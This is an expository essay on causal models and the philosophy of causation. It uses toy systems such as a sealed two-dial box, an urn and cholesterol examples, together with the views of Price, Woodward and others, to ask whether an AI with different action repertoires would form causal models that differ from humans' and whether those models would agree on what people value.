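# Whether an AI that can act on the world in different ways would have a different causal model from ours

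## Causal models and what an agent can do to the world

A causal model describes what depends on what in some part of the world, so that one can work out what would happen if someone changed something. People form these models largely by acting. A child, for example, learns what a light switch does by flipping it. But people can act only on some things, at certain sizes and speeds. An artificial intelligence (AI) more capable than any person might act on other things, or on the same things in finer detail or much faster. Would it then have a different causal model from ours? If so, would the two models still agree about the things people care about?

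*A phenomenological account for causality in terms of elementary actions* (Janzing and Garrido Mejia, 2024) describes a toy system in which two agents end up with opposite causal models. It works like a sealed box containing four voltages, X1, X2, Y1 and Y2. Inside, Y1 copies X1 and X2 copies Y2, and there are no other connections. The front has two dials. One shows X, the average of X1 and X2, and the other shows Y, the average of Y1 and Y2. Someone who only watches the dials always sees the same number on both.

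Now suppose two people, Ruth and Karl, have different knobs. Ruth can turn X1 and Y1. When she raises X1 by 2, Y1 follows, and both dials go up by 1. When she forces Y1 up by 2, overriding the copying, only the Y dial moves. Karl can turn X2 and Y2. When he raises Y2, both dials move, but when he raises X2, only the X dial moves. Both use sound experimental methods and read their results correctly, yet Ruth concludes that X causes Y and Karl concludes that Y causes X.

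Janzing and Garrido Mejia take the case to suggest that even the direction of causation between the dials depends on which actions are available, as well as on the system. An obvious reply is that the dials are poor variables. Someone who opened the box would draw four voltages and two separate arrows, and Ruth and Karl could both accept that drawing. Much of the debate is about whether this reply always works.

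### Watching and intervening

A causal model consists of a set of variables, arrows from causes to effects, and a rule for each variable stating how it depends on its direct causes. A standard example, found in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, has variables for air pressure (A), the reading on a barometer (B) and whether a storm comes (S). Pressure affects both the barometer and the weather, so arrows run from A to B and from A to S, but there is no arrow between B and S.

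Put in some invented numbers. Pressure is low on 30% of days. The barometer reads low on 90% of the low-pressure days and, being imperfect, on 10% of the others. Storms come on 60% of the low-pressure days and 10% of the others. The probability of any combination of values is then a product with one factor for each variable:

$$p(a,b,s)=p(a)\,p(b\mid a)\,p(s\mid a)$$

The same holds for a model of any size. Writing $\mathrm{pa}_i$ for the values of the parents of $x_i$ (the variables with arrows pointing straight into it), the factorisation is

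$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i\mid \mathrm{pa}_i)$$

On these numbers, a storm comes on 25% of all days, but on just under 50% of days when the barometer reads low, because a low reading is good evidence of low pressure. If someone instead pushes the needle to "low" on days picked by a coin toss, its position no longer depends on the pressure and so is not evidence of it. The chance of a storm on those days is still 25%.

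In the model, that push is an *intervention*, an operation that sets or changes one variable's rule and leaves the other rules alone. Here it replaces the factor p(b | a) with "B is low" and keeps p(a) and p(s | a) unchanged. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes the resulting probability as p(s | do(b)) to distinguish it from the ordinary p(s | b). *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) illustrates the difference with smoke. Seeing smoke raises the probability of fire, but making smoke with a smoke machine doesn't necessarily do so.

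Observation alone often can't determine which way causation runs. Air pressure drives both the barometer and the storm, so the two go together but become independent once you know the pressure. The same pattern would hold if the barometer drove the pressure and the pressure drove the storm, or if the storm drove the pressure and the pressure drove the barometer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives the general version of this equivalence. Moving the barometer's needle helps distinguish the cases, because doing so would bring on storms if the barometer drove the pressure.

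*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contains worked examples of two models that match on everything one could passively observe but differ under intervention. It also contains less intuitive examples of models that match on the results of interventions but differ on passive observations. An agent that had learned only from its own interventions could therefore still fail to predict how other agents in the same environment will behave.

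### Actions are not interventions

An *action* is something an agent can do in the world, such as pushing a needle, opening a window or passing a law. It differs from an intervention, which is a change to a variable in a model, because one can describe an action without deciding which variable of which model it changes.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses two cases against theories that define causes through free action. In one, the person at the barometer first checks the air pressure, and tends to push the needle down when the pressure is low. The push is as free as any human act and the needle goes where the person wants it, yet low readings still go along with storms. In the other, a drug trial, handing out a useless pill makes patients feel better. The experimenter controls who swallows the pill, and recovery follows, but not through the pill's chemistry.

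Or suppose somebody carries the barometer up a mountain. The needle drops because the pressure around the instrument is lower, but no storm follows. The model has one pressure variable, A, where the walker needs two, the pressure at the instrument and the pressure over the region. The walk did not override the needle, which still responds to the surrounding air, and it did not change A either, if a low value of A is supposed to bring storms at the usual rate. Janzing and Garrido Mejia say much the same about temperature. The temperature right next to a sensor and the mean for the whole region largely coincide while everyone just watches, but they diverge once somebody acts.

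In *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025) illustrate the difficulty with a dialogue. Sofia is certain that one quantity causes another. She asks Omar to test this by setting the supposed effect to 5, and predicts that the supposed cause will keep its usual spread. Omar's action sets the effect to 5, but it also fixes the supposed cause at 1. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on both. Omar keeps trying until the result matches her prediction, and she declares that she was right. The problem is that she accepted an action as the correct intervention only when its result fitted her model, so no result could have counted against it.

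Jørgensen and colleagues prove that no rule with four reasonable-sounding properties can match actions to interventions and avoid this circularity, so the problem isn't only due to Sofia's stubbornness. Scientists manage despite this because they share mostly unwritten conventions about what a proper experiment looks like. Jørgensen and colleagues see less reason to expect a human scientist and a language model to share such conventions when the model proposes the experiments and then judges the results.

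### How repertoires differ

An *action repertoire* is the set of actions an agent can carry out, and is distinct from a causal model. For example, *Unintended Consequences* (2026), a mathematical account of an agent who learns causes by intervening, defines the available actions separately from the possible causal relations. Repertoires can differ in which variables they affect, how fine-grained the actions are, and the timescale on which they work.

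The easiest difference to see between agents is in which things they can change. People can flip switches but cannot move continental plates, so they learn about the effects of plate movement from seismologists' simulations and from movements that occur naturally. Another of Janzing and Garrido Mejia's examples, a photograph of a dog snapping at a sausage, can be applied to an AI. A person in the room could take the sausage away, and the dog would probably lose interest. An image-editing system can remove only the pixels that depict the sausage, and doing so leaves the pixels that depict the dog unchanged. An agent that could only edit the image would therefore find no causal arrow from sausage to dog.

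*Grain* is how finely a repertoire, or a model, distinguishes states of the world. People mostly handle whole objects. In *Causality in the human niche*, Lange and Kording (2025) contrast an account of a broken vase in which stress and cracks spread through a network of molecules with one in which a cat knocked the vase off a shelf. They link the human preference for coarse accounts like the second to limited attention and working memory, and to coarse goals. An AI that ran a large building with a separate valve for every room would have a finer repertoire than a tenant with one thermostat. The tenant can set the average temperature to 20 degrees, but the AI could choose whether to reach that average with every room at 20 or with half the rooms at 10 and half at 30.

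*Timescale* covers how quickly an agent can act and how long its projects can run. Janzing and Garrido Mejia consider a household's hourly electricity use. A resident who puts off running the dishwasher until later in the evening lowers consumption in one hour and raises it in another. An agent that could observe and influence only daily totals would find no effect. An AI trading program can place and cancel orders within milliseconds. At that speed, a price's reaction to a piece of news, which a human investor treats as one event, is a long series of steps, and the program can act between them.

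The tasks an AI takes on can also get longer. Levine reports that by May 2026 AI systems succeeded about half the time at software tasks that take a skilled human about sixteen hours, up from tasks of a few seconds in 2019. These times measure how difficult the tasks are, not how long the AI spends on them, but harder tasks generally require longer chains of action.

An AI's repertoire need not contain ours. A program that trades in milliseconds may have no way of picking up a cup.

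### How models differ

Two causal models can differ in their variables, in their arrows, or in the size of the effects. Ruth's model of the box has two variables, while a model drawn with the lid off has four. Ruth and Karl use the same two variables but draw the arrow between them in opposite directions.

Causal models with different variables are often compatible. In a model of a gas grill that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses, the gas level affects the flame and the flame cooks the meat. A model without the flame has an arrow straight from gas to meat. The two models don't contradict each other, because "direct cause" always means direct relative to the variables in the model. The theory of causal abstraction defines this kind of fit precisely. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) requires a coarse and a fine model to be interventionally consistent, which means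 that intervening and then summarising gives the same result as summarising and then intervening.

Some AI systems already construct their own variables. *QCC-WM* (2026) presents a *world model*, an agent's internal means of predicting what follows from its actions. This model compresses visual scenes into larger units in a way that depends on the actions. The paper notes that feeding actions into such a system does not guarantee that the units it forms are the true causal variables.

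Differences in effect size can do as much damage as reversed arrows. Jørgensen and colleagues give a simplified example in which two kinds of cholesterol, LDL and HDL, vary independently and by the same amount. A heart-disease score goes up by 2 for each unit of LDL and down by 1 for each unit of HDL. Total cholesterol is a *macro-variable*, one that summarises finer ones. Someone who records only the total and the score will find that the score rises by ½ for each unit of the total.

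If an action then raises LDL by one unit, total cholesterol also rises by one. The coarse model predicts that the score will rise by ½, but it actually rises by 2. If the action raises HDL by one unit instead, total cholesterol rises by the same amount, but the score falls by 1. Raising total cholesterol is an *ambiguous manipulation* because it can be done in several more specific ways that have different effects.

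Whether this counts against the coarse model depends on which actions the agent can take. Suppose the only available diet raises LDL and HDL equally. Raising each by half a unit changes the score by 2 × ½ − ½ = ½, as the coarse model predicts, so an agent that can only use this diet would never find an error in the model. If the agent can also use a drug that changes only LDL, the model fails. Jørgensen and colleagues conclude more generally that a causal model has to meet more conditions when the set of actions is larger. If there are no actions to test, every model that fits the observations passes. So a model that works for everything people can do may still be wrong about what a more capable agent can do.

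### Agreement about what people value

An AI's model could differ from ours in many of these ways without giving anyone reason to mind. A difference between states or outcomes is a *value-relevant distinction* if it changes how good they are by human standards. Whether a vase is whole or broken is value-relevant, at least to its owner, but whether it broke into 200 pieces or 300 is not.

Agreement on value-relevant distinctions requires less than agreement on the whole model. Two models that agree on everything have the same variables, arrows and effect sizes, so they give every outcome of every action the same probability. To agree on value-relevant distinctions, they need only give the same *total* probability, for each action, to each group of equally good outcomes. Full agreement guarantees this, since each total is the sum of the probabilities within the group, but the converse fails.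 For example, one model may make 200 pieces the most likely result of dropping the vase and another may make it 300. If people care only whether the vase breaks, and both models give that a 95% probability, the models still agree on the value-relevant distinction.

The weaker demand can still be hard to meet. Heart disease is a highly value-relevant outcome, and the total-cholesterol model is badly wrong about it for anyone who has the LDL drug. Whether the demand is met also depends on which actions the comparison covers, because a human model and an AI's model might match on everything people can do but differ on things only the AI can do.

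### Four views

There are four main views of how much an AI's causal model could differ from ours. Causal perspectivalists think some causal facts are true only relative to an agent's standpoint, so new ways of acting can bring new causes and effects. Interventionists such as the philosopher James Woodward tie causation to what would happen under an intervention, whether or not anyone could carry it out, so new ways of acting can only reveal causal relations that already existed. Perspectival realists think knowledge always comes from a standpoint but is still knowledge of one mind-independent world, so two different models could both be correct. Finally, some theorists of agency argue that sufficiently capable agents will converge on the same model. Proponents of these views disagree about whether finer or faster actions can reverse the direction of a causal arrow or only add detail, whether,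 as Levine worries, an alien mind might divide the world into concepts that ours cannot express, and what would make the models agree about the outcomes people value.

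## The view that an agent's available actions decide what causes what

Causal perspectivalism grew out of an attempt to explain causes as means to ends. *Causal Projectivism, Agency, and Objectivity* (Popa, 2016) discusses a definition that the philosopher Huw Price gave in 1991. On this definition, an event A causes a distinct event B if and only if bringing about A, rather than not-A, would be an effective strategy for a free agent who wanted B above everything else. Such an agent acts to make B as probable as possible.

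By this test, low air pressure causes storms but a low barometer reading doesn't, because pushing the needle down wouldn't help someone bring about a storm.

Price and Peter Menzies developed the idea in a 1993 article, *Causation as a Secondary Quality*, by comparing causation with colour. On one standard account, an object is red if it would look red to a normal observer in normal conditions. Redness then depends partly on human eyesight, though tomatoes really are red and people can be wrong about what is red. Menzies and Price thought that causation depends on our ability to act, much as colour depends on our ability to see.

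One worry is that the definition would be circular, because bringing something about is already a kind of causing. Menzies and Price answered that people learn from an early age, through their own actions, what it is to do one thing and thereby achieve another, just as they learn "red" from samples. In *Causation, Intervention and Agency*, Price (2014) prefers to give up trying to define causation in simpler terms. He wants to explain why creatures like us came to think causally at all. For that explanation, our ancestors had to be agents but didn't need a concept of agency.

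Price also accepts that free actions can mislead, as in the trial of the useless pill. He compares this with judging the colour of a tie under a shop's odd lighting. First impressions are usually right, and people learn when to correct them.

### Why causes come before effects

In *The Time-Asymmetry of Causation*, Price and Weslake ask why causes typically precede their effects. The basic dynamical laws of physics work equally well in either direction of time, so they don't obviously explain this. In *Causal Perspectivalism*, Price (2005) looks for an explanation in the situation of somebody making a decision.

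A person deciding what to do divides matters into *options*, which she takes to be up to her, and *fixtures*, which are everything else. She controls some options directly, such as whether to flip a switch, and others indirectly, such as whether the room is lit. Anything she knows, or could find out before she chooses, has to be a fixture, because she can't coherently treat something as both already known and up to her. People can find out a lot about the past before they act and much less about the future. The past is therefore fixed for them and their options are in the future, so the means they find for their ends come before those ends.

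Price then imagines agents in a part of the universe where the thermodynamic arrow, the direction in which heat spreads and disorder grows, is reversed. They would remember what we call the future and make plans about what we call the past, so they would disagree with us about which of two connected events was the cause.

Price thinks neither side would be wrong. He compares "cause" with "foreigner", a word that people on each side of a border correctly apply to people on the other. Foreigners are real, and we can count them and can wrongly take someone for one, but who counts as a foreigner depends on where the speaker belongs.

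Price uses another case to argue that the direction of causation need not be the same for everybody. Suppose that two wormholes connect our region of space to a distant one, and that a clock sent through the first comes out running in the opposite direction in time to a clock sent through the second. Price thinks that what we could bring about in the distant region, and by doing what, depends on which wormhole we use, and that nothing else could settle it.

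Other philosophers link causal thinking to practice without accepting this view. Jason DeWitt argues that Price's positive argument rests on an unacceptable premise. DeWitt proposes instead that human concerns and practices guide how we identify causes, but that the causal relation itself doesn't depend on anyone's standpoint.

### Agents with different powers

If causes are means by which agents can bring about effects, it seems that what causes what should change whenever agents gain or lose an ability. On a crude reading of the theory, the movement of continental plates would not cause earthquakes until somebody built a machine that could push the plates.

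Menzies and Price replied that people extend causal claims by analogy. An agent can use one event to bring about another because of intrinsic features of the situation, and people who meet a similar pair of events elsewhere infer that the first causes the second there too. Agents with greater or lesser powers would therefore recognise the same range of causal relations, so long as they all reasoned this way.

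Menzies and Price allowed one exception, for beings that can't act. They thought that the intelligent trees imagined by the philosopher Michael Dummett, which observe the world but can't do anything to it, would have no concept of causation. Price (2024) still insists on this distinction between spectators and agents in *The Practical arrow*.

Woodward objects that small models often leave out processes that matter at full size, so only a *causal* resemblance would justify the inference from the model to the full-size system. Price answers that his opponents need a similar inference, since we all believe there are causes inside the sun, where nobody will ever intervene. He argues that the agency theorist can appeal to whatever justifies that belief.

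That seems a fair answer to Woodward, but it doesn't make the analogies reliable. Someone who knew the effects of total cholesterol only from the balanced diet would underestimate the LDL drug's harm by a factor of four.

Popa starts from Price's claim that causation has to be understood through the agent's perspective. She adds that the relevant part of this perspective is the division into options and fixtures, which all deliberating agents make even when they put different things on each side. She concludes that causal claims depend on agency but not on the goals, beliefs or abilities of a particular agent.

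Popa introduces a "detached agent" to get from one agent's experience to a claim that all agents can share. This agent moves from "I can bring about Y through X" to "X is a means of bringing about Y". Her example is an accountant who wants to be a writer but can't make a living from it, and so treats keeping the job as fixed. The accountant can still see that long hours in the office might affect the writing.

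None of these philosophers was writing about AI here, but their views apply to it fairly clearly. An AI that compares possible actions, predicts their results and then picks one is deliberating forward in time, whatever the actions are. On Popa's account, it therefore has the same standpoint as a human planner. It may know of causes that people have missed, but it shouldn't find that we have cause and effect reversed. So the older theory predicts that humans and any forward-looking AI will agree about what causes what, even though critics call the theory subjective.

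Price does allow some milder variation. When a patient dies for lack of antibiotics, nobody holds a stranger in a distant city responsible, although the patient would have lived if the stranger had brought some. We treat the stranger's behaviour as fixed. An AI that could contact anyone in the world within a second might treat it as something it could change, and so count the stranger's absence as a cause. The AI would then disagree with us about which factors to take seriously, but not about the direction of the causal arrows.

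The prediction of agreement has a weak point, however. Popa's detached agent needs "X is a means of bringing about Y" to be simply true or false. In the case of Ruth, Karl and the box with two dials it is neither, because raising X is a means of raising Y if you use Ruth's knob for X1, but not if you use Karl's for X2. We can't use the direction of time to decide between Ruth and Karl, since both deliberate forward in time and the example doesn't make either dial move before the other.

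### Starting from actions

In *Phenomenological Causality*, Janzing and Garrido Mejia (2022) offer a theory for cases like this. They want to avoid the kind of circularity Sofia ran into with Omar. To know that an action intervenes only on X, one must already know something about what causes what.

One might open a machine and follow its wires to find out which voltage a knob controls. Janzing and Garrido Mejia reply that this is the same sort of task as following a wire from one voltage to another, so it is strange to expect it to be easier. Many quantities also have no wires to follow. For example, it is unclear which of the policies that raise gross national product should count as interventions on gross national product itself.

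They therefore begin with a set of *elementary actions* and define causal direction by what these actions change. In one example, from a real experiment, a child places a ball at a position X on a sloping track, and sensors at the bottom measure its speed Y. An older child tends to start the ball higher up, which changes how often each position occurs but not how fast a ball from a given position goes. Moving the sensors further along changes the measured speed for each position but not the positions. Each change takes one simple step.

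P(X) is the distribution of X, meaning how often X takes each of its values, and P(Y | X) is the distribution of Y at each value of X. Under Definition 1 in the paper, X causes Y whenever every elementary action is one of two kinds.

- It changes P(X) and preserves P(Y | X).
- It preserves P(X) and changes P(Y | X).

Researchers usually assume that in a causal system, the distribution of a cause and the way its effect depends on it can be changed separately. Janzing and Garrido Mejia use this property to define causation, so an action that changes both rules out an arrow from the one variable to the other.

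Some invented numbers show why the ball track doesn't pass the test in both directions. Suppose the child starts the ball high half the time, and it arrives fast on 90% of the high starts and 20% of the low ones. Overall, 55% of runs are fast, and 82% of those started high. If an older child starts the ball high 80% of the time, 76% of runs are fast, and 95% of those started high. Replacing the child changes both P(Y) and P(X | Y), so it isn't an allowed action if speed is supposed to cause position.

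Janzing and Garrido Mejia prove that this holds more generally. X and Y must have the same finite number of values, every combination of values must be possible, and the table of joint probabilities must have full rank, which rules out, for instance, two starting positions that give exactly the same distribution of speeds. Suppose that an action changes p(x) to a new distribution p̃(x) and preserves p(y | x), but that p(x | y) also stays the same. Then

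$$\frac{\tilde p(x)\,p(y\mid x)}{\tilde p(y)}=\frac{p(x)\,p(y\mid x)}{p(y)}$$

Cancelling p(y | x) leaves p̃(x)p(y) = p(x)p̃(y), and summing over y gives p̃(x) = p(x), which contradicts the assumption that p(x) changed. The full-rank condition ensures that p(y) changes too.

The causal direction therefore depends on which actions count as elementary. Someone could both replace the child and move the sensors, tuning the two changes so that P(Y) changed and P(X | Y) didn't. If that were one elementary action, the arrow from position to speed would no longer hold. Janzing and Garrido Mejia exclude it because it takes several coordinated steps. That is reasonable for people with a ball track, but they admit that their framework doesn't explain why some actions are more elementary than others. This matters for AI because an AI might do in one routine step what takes a person many.

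### Three agents and two dials

We can now test the definition on the sealed box. Since Y1 = X1 and X2 = Y2, both dials show the same average, (X1 + Y2)/2, until somebody overrides the copying. The table shows how each possible action affects the dials and whether Definition 1 allows that action under each of the two possible arrows.

| Action | Change in X | Change in Y | Allowed if X causes Y? | Allowed if Y causes X? |
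|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise X1 by 2 | +1 | +1 | Yes | Yes |
| Force Y1 up by 2 | 0 | +1 | Yes | No |
| Raise Y2 by 2 | +1 | +1 | Yes | Yes |
| Force X2 up by 2 | +1 | 0 | No | Yes |

Ruth has the first two actions. When she raises X1, P(X) shifts upwards but the dials still match, so P(Y | X) stays the same. This action would be equally acceptable if Y caused X. (The proof above doesn't apply, because mismatched dials have zero probability.) Her other action, forcing Y1 up, doesn't change P(X) and makes Y equal to X + 1, which is acceptable if X causes Y. But it changes P(Y), and also P(X | Y), since X is now Y − 1. That rules out an arrow from Y to X, so Ruth concludes that X causes Y.

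Karl has the last two actions. Raising Y2 moves both dials together, which is compatible with either causal direction. Forcing X2 up changes P(X | Y) but not P(Y), which is consistent with Y causing X. It also changes both P(X) and P(Y | X), which rules out X causing Y. So Karl can only conclude that Y causes X.

Now give all four knobs to a third person, Mira. Her action on X2 rules out an arrow from X to Y, and her action on Y1 rules out an arrow from Y to X, so she finds no single arrow between the averages. If she opens the box, she finds two separate links, one from X1 to Y1 and one from Y2 to X2. Each of her knobs then changes just one of the four factors in

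$$p(x_1)\,p(y_1\mid x_1)\,p(y_2)\,p(x_2\mid y_2)$$

Even with the box shut, Mira could work out that the dials behave like two effects of a common cause, because two of her knobs move both dials, one moves only X and one moves only Y. The common cause would be (X1 + Y2)/2, the average of the two voltages that the other voltages copy.

This is a large concession to critics of perspectivalism. It supports the obvious reply that the dials are poor variables, since Ruth and Karl could both accept Mira's four-variable model. The example also starts from causal facts about the voltages that hold no matter who turns the knobs, and only the arrow between the averages depends on the agent's available actions.

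The definition also limits how a more powerful agent's causal model could differ from a weaker agent's. Since *every* elementary action has to fit, an arrow that one action rules out stays ruled out however many other actions the agent gains. Mira can do everything Ruth can, so her model could lack Ruth's arrow but could not contain Karl's. An AI could find one of our arrows reversed only if it lacked some of our actions or if some of them were no longer elementary for it.

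### When opening the box doesn't help

Janzing and Garrido Mejia also give examples without a hidden layer. In one, an urn holds red and blue balls. A player can swap a red ball for a blue one or the reverse, and can add or remove red balls but not blue ones. Swaps change both counts and keep the total fixed, while adding or removing a red ball changes only the red count. On a version of the definition for individual cases, the number of blue balls therefore causes the number of red ones. If the player could add and remove blue balls instead of red ones, the number of red balls would cause the number of blue ones.

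Suppose the urn holds balls of many colours arranged in a chain, and each swap replaces a ball with one of a neighbouring colour. Balls enter and leave the urn only at one end of the chain, and moving that entrance to the other end reverses every causal arrow. Janzing and Garrido Mejia acknowledge that this conflicts with the usual idea that each link is a separate mechanism, and that readers may doubt the causal reading because of it.

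How much hangs on the arrow? Let the urn start with k_b blue and k_r red balls, let N1 be the number of swaps from red to blue minus the number of swaps back, and let N2 be the number of red balls added minus the number removed. The final counts are

$$K_b=k_b+N_1,\qquad K_r=k_r-N_1+N_2$$

These equations describe what the moves do, without any arrow between the counts. Since N1 = K_b − k_b, one can rewrite the second as

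$$K_r=(k_r+k_b)-K_b+N_2$$

Now the red count depends on the blue count, and the arrow from blue to red represents this dependence. The two versions give the same result for every sequence of moves, so a critic can keep the first version and say that only the moves are causes.

Janzing and Garrido Mejia discuss that option for boxes with knobs and call it a "cheap" solution, because it means giving up on a causal understanding of the inside of the box. They also show that their arrows fit into larger models. If independent chance events or other variables in the world control the different kinds of move, the urn's arrows join up with the arrows outside it, and the probabilities still factorise as they should, as long as the combined arrows don't form a loop. That is a good reason to think the arrows are useful, but two agents who drew them differently could still agree about what every move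 would do.

In another of their examples, the causal direction reverses when individual sales are added up into daily totals. A customer puts money into a cigarette machine and a packet comes out, so in each sale the money is the cause. Over a day, persuading some smokers not to buy lowers both the number of packets sold and the takings, while a very small price rise changes only the takings. By the definition, the day's sales therefore cause the day's takings. The two arrows don't contradict each other, since they connect different variables, but one can't always infer the coarse arrow from the fine one.

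The list of available actions may not be enough to decide what causes what either. Suppose a rabbit keeper can change the number of rabbits, the amount of food or the rabbits' appetite. If there is plenty of food, adding rabbits raises the total eaten but not the amount each rabbit eats, while increasing their appetite raises both. So the amount per rabbit causes the total. If food is short, adding rabbits lowers the amount per rabbit but doesn't change the total, while adding food raises both. So the total now causes the amount per rabbit. The direction of causation changes even though the keeper has the same options, because those options have different effects when food is short.

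Causal arrows can reverse even for a single agent. Cohen (2022), in *Towards a Grounded Theory of Causation for Embodied AI*, describes a robot arm that sets up dominoes, chooses one to push and waits for the rest to fall. If it pushes the left end of a row, each domino knocks over its neighbour on the right, and if it pushes the right end, all those arrows reverse. Cohen treats actions as maps from one state of the world to another, and concludes that no single graph easily covers even this simple setting. But the robot can represent both directions without contradiction, because its model includes which domino it pushes. Ruth and Karl could also represent both directions if each included the other's knobs in their model.

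### A machine with a causal viewpoint

Critics often object that agency theories make causation depend on humans. *Physical grounds for causal perspectivalism* (Milburn and Shrapnel, 2020) responds by describing a causal agent as a machine. The machine occupies a limited region of space and time, and a power source keeps it away from thermal equilibrium, the state in which nothing more would happen. It has sensors that the world can change, actuators that can change the world, and a memory that records both. A learning component learns how the sensor records depend on the actuator records.

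The physics of its sensors and actuators gives the machine a direction in time. An actuator does work on the world and loses free energy (roughly, energy available for work), while the world does work on a sensor, which gains free energy. Reversing time in Milburn and Shrapnel's equations swaps the roles of sensors and actuators.

Milburn and Shrapnel's simplest example is a machine that fires particles at a hill. Low-energy particles roll back, while high-energy ones cross over and don't return. The machine fires both kinds equally often at first, and it gets a reward whenever a particle comes back. It learns that firing a low-energy particle brings one back, so it fires more of those. An outside observer who can't read the machine's records sees only that its particles now heat a distant absorber more slowly. Milburn and Shrapnel hold that causal relations belong to the machine's perspective,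 as relations between what it did and what it sensed, and that thermodynamics is enough to describe what the outside observer sees.

In *Causal asymmetry from the perspective of a causal agent* (2021), Evans, Milburn and Shrapnel use this machine to defend Price. They add that learning gives off heat and can't run in reverse, so such an agent can act only towards the future and learn only about the past. Agents in a region with a single thermodynamic direction will therefore agree on the direction of time. Computers and robots also give off heat, which is a physical reason to expect that causes will precede effects in an AI's causal model, as they do in ours.

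Evans and colleagues also claim that machines with the same kinds of sensors, actuators and learning component should arrive at the same causal model of a system, within some margin of error. They write that a machine with vastly different equipment might reach "a completely different model" of the same system. Their example is an agent that can only emit and detect light.

The example supports only a weaker claim. An agent that interacts only with light will have a smaller model than ours, but the two models need not conflict. Evans and colleagues don't describe two forward-looking agents who draw opposite arrows between the same variables, as Ruth and Karl do. They give good reasons to think that sharing equipment is enough for agreement, but they don't show that it is necessary. They also note that scientific instruments extend what an agent can sense and do. People learned about X-rays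 and radio waves through such instruments, without any change to their own senses.

The physical model also leaves open what the learned relations connect. Strictly, they connect records inside the machine, which the machine then projects onto the world. Evans and colleagues accept that this is consistent with an external reality independent of anyone's perspective when the machine is built from classical parts, but they doubt that it is for quantum agents. A quantum agent that probed light through its electric field would learn different causal relations from one that counted photons, even in the same surroundings.

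## The view that causal facts do not depend on who can act

Interventionists agree that people came to think about causes because they act, but deny that causes depend on anyone acting. In a passage Popa quotes, Woodward says that when we bring about B by bringing about A, we exploit a relationship that can exist without any experience of agency. A light switch works because of its wiring, which would still run to the lamp if nobody could reach the switch. If Woodward is right, an AI that gains a new ability may discover or use causes, but it doesn't create them.

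### Changes that nobody has to make

To define causation without mentioning agents, Woodward describes the kind of change that would reveal a cause. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article, he calls such a change "surgical". Suppose a process I changes X, and we want to know whether X causes Y. The change is surgical if I meets four conditions.

- I alone determines the value of X, overriding X's usual causes.
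- I doesn't affect Y by any route that bypasses X.
- No cause of I affects Y by a route that bypasses X.
- I leaves Y's other causes as they were, except any that lie on the path from I through X to Y.

Handing over the useless pill fails the second condition, because doing so helps patients whatever the pill contains. Pushing the barometer needle after checking the air pressure fails the third, because the pressure influences both the push and the storm.

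None of Woodward's conditions for an intervention refers to a person, so a landslide could meet them. *Intervention and Experiment* describes natural experiments, in which nature or society supplies the conditions that an experimenter would have created if she could. It calls these "pseudo-interventions", but some of them are interventions by Woodward's definition.

Woodward then defines X as a direct cause of Y, relative to a set of variables V, if and only if some possible surgical change to X would change Y, or the probabilities of Y's values, when every other variable in V is held fixed at some value.

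Fixing the other variables matters when effects cancel out. Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure by 10 points but also makes people crave salt, which raises it by 10. A doctor who can only prescribe the drug will find no effect. A hospital that also controls its patients' meals will find a drop of 10 points. The doctor is right that the drug makes no difference overall, but the drug is a direct cause of lower blood pressure relative to a set of variables that includes salt intake. This was true before any hospital could control meals, and controlling them let the hospital discover the cause and use it.

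For Woodward, a surgical change counts as "possible" in this definition if we can use well-supported science to give a coherent answer about what would follow, even if there is no physical way to make the change. The moon's gravity causes the tides, but there may be no physical way to change the moon's pull surgically, because anything massive enough to shift the moon would probably also pull on the sea. Woodward thinks it is enough that we can use Newton's theory to work out how the tides would differ if the moon's pull did. Causal claims about the very early universe, which was too hot for atoms and so for agents, can be true for the same reason.

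This view may not extend to the universe as a whole. Pearl argues that causation disappears from a model of the entire universe because nothing outside the model is left to intervene. Other philosophers dispute this, and Woodward leaves the question open. The dispute doesn't affect ordinary causal claims about drugs, storms or software, but if Pearl is right, even interventionists must distinguish the system from whatever acts on it.

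### Experiments and the people who run them

Woodward argues that if the causal link between A and B depended on our ability to use it, we would create the link by acquiring that ability, and he thinks people plainly don't have that power. He also asks why animals would have evolved to distinguish causes from correlations if the world contained only correlations.

His most practical criticism, which Popa quotes, is that it is hard to make sense of testing a causal claim by experiment if the experimenter's own beliefs or expectations help make the claim true.

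Price answers the first criticism by again comparing causation to colour. Sunsets would have been red even if nobody had evolved to see them, he says, because we apply our actual standards when we describe that situation. He answers the second by saying that words like "here" and "now" also reflect the speaker's position, and nobody finds it mysterious that creatures who need to use maps have such words.

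Price also answers the criticism about experiments. He says people must treat their causal judgements as open to correction. An agent's standpoint helps determine what her causal claims mean, but the world determines whether they are true. Ruth might expect the Y dial to stay still when she raises X1, but it would move anyway. Woodward's criticism therefore works against a theory on which beliefs make causal claims true, but not against one on which abilities do. Popa adds that the experimenter's abilities are not a problem as long as every agent shares them.

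But Ruth and Karl don't share theirs, and neither can run an experiment that would show the other to be wrong. Woodward's account is more useful here, because it takes "if X were set to this value, Y would take that one" to be a claim about *every* surgical change that gives X the value, at least in the circumstances the model is meant for. You can raise the average X by raising X1, which moves the Y dial, or by raising X2, which doesn't, so there is no single answer to what happens to Y when X goes up. The same is true in the other direction, from Y to X. So an interventionist who allows all four knobs can say that both arrows were mistakes, as Mira found.

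Price replies that if the direction of causation had nothing to do with us, we would have to wonder whether causes really come before effects in distant galaxies. But Price and Woodward both have to extend causal claims to places nobody can reach, so this shows only that Woodward has no better access to remote causes than Price does. It isn't a reason to think there are no facts about those causes.

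The dispute also matters less for AI than it might seem. Woodward (2007) distinguishes three sorts of agent. One knows only what its own manipulations do. Another understands that other agents can exploit the same relationships. The most advanced understands that these relationships also hold where there are no agents. An objectivist would expect every agent of the most advanced sort to find the same causal relations. Price disagrees, but his clearest counterexample is an agent that lives backwards in time, unlike an AI that plans ahead.

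### Who chooses the variables

Woodward's definition makes direct causation relative to a set of variables, which somebody has to choose. The philosopher Michael Strevens objected that this makes causation depend on one's perspective. As Popa recounts, Woodward replied that adding variables can reveal causal links but can't remove any. If we add the flame to a model of the gas grill, the gas is no longer a direct cause of the cooked meat, but it is still a cause.

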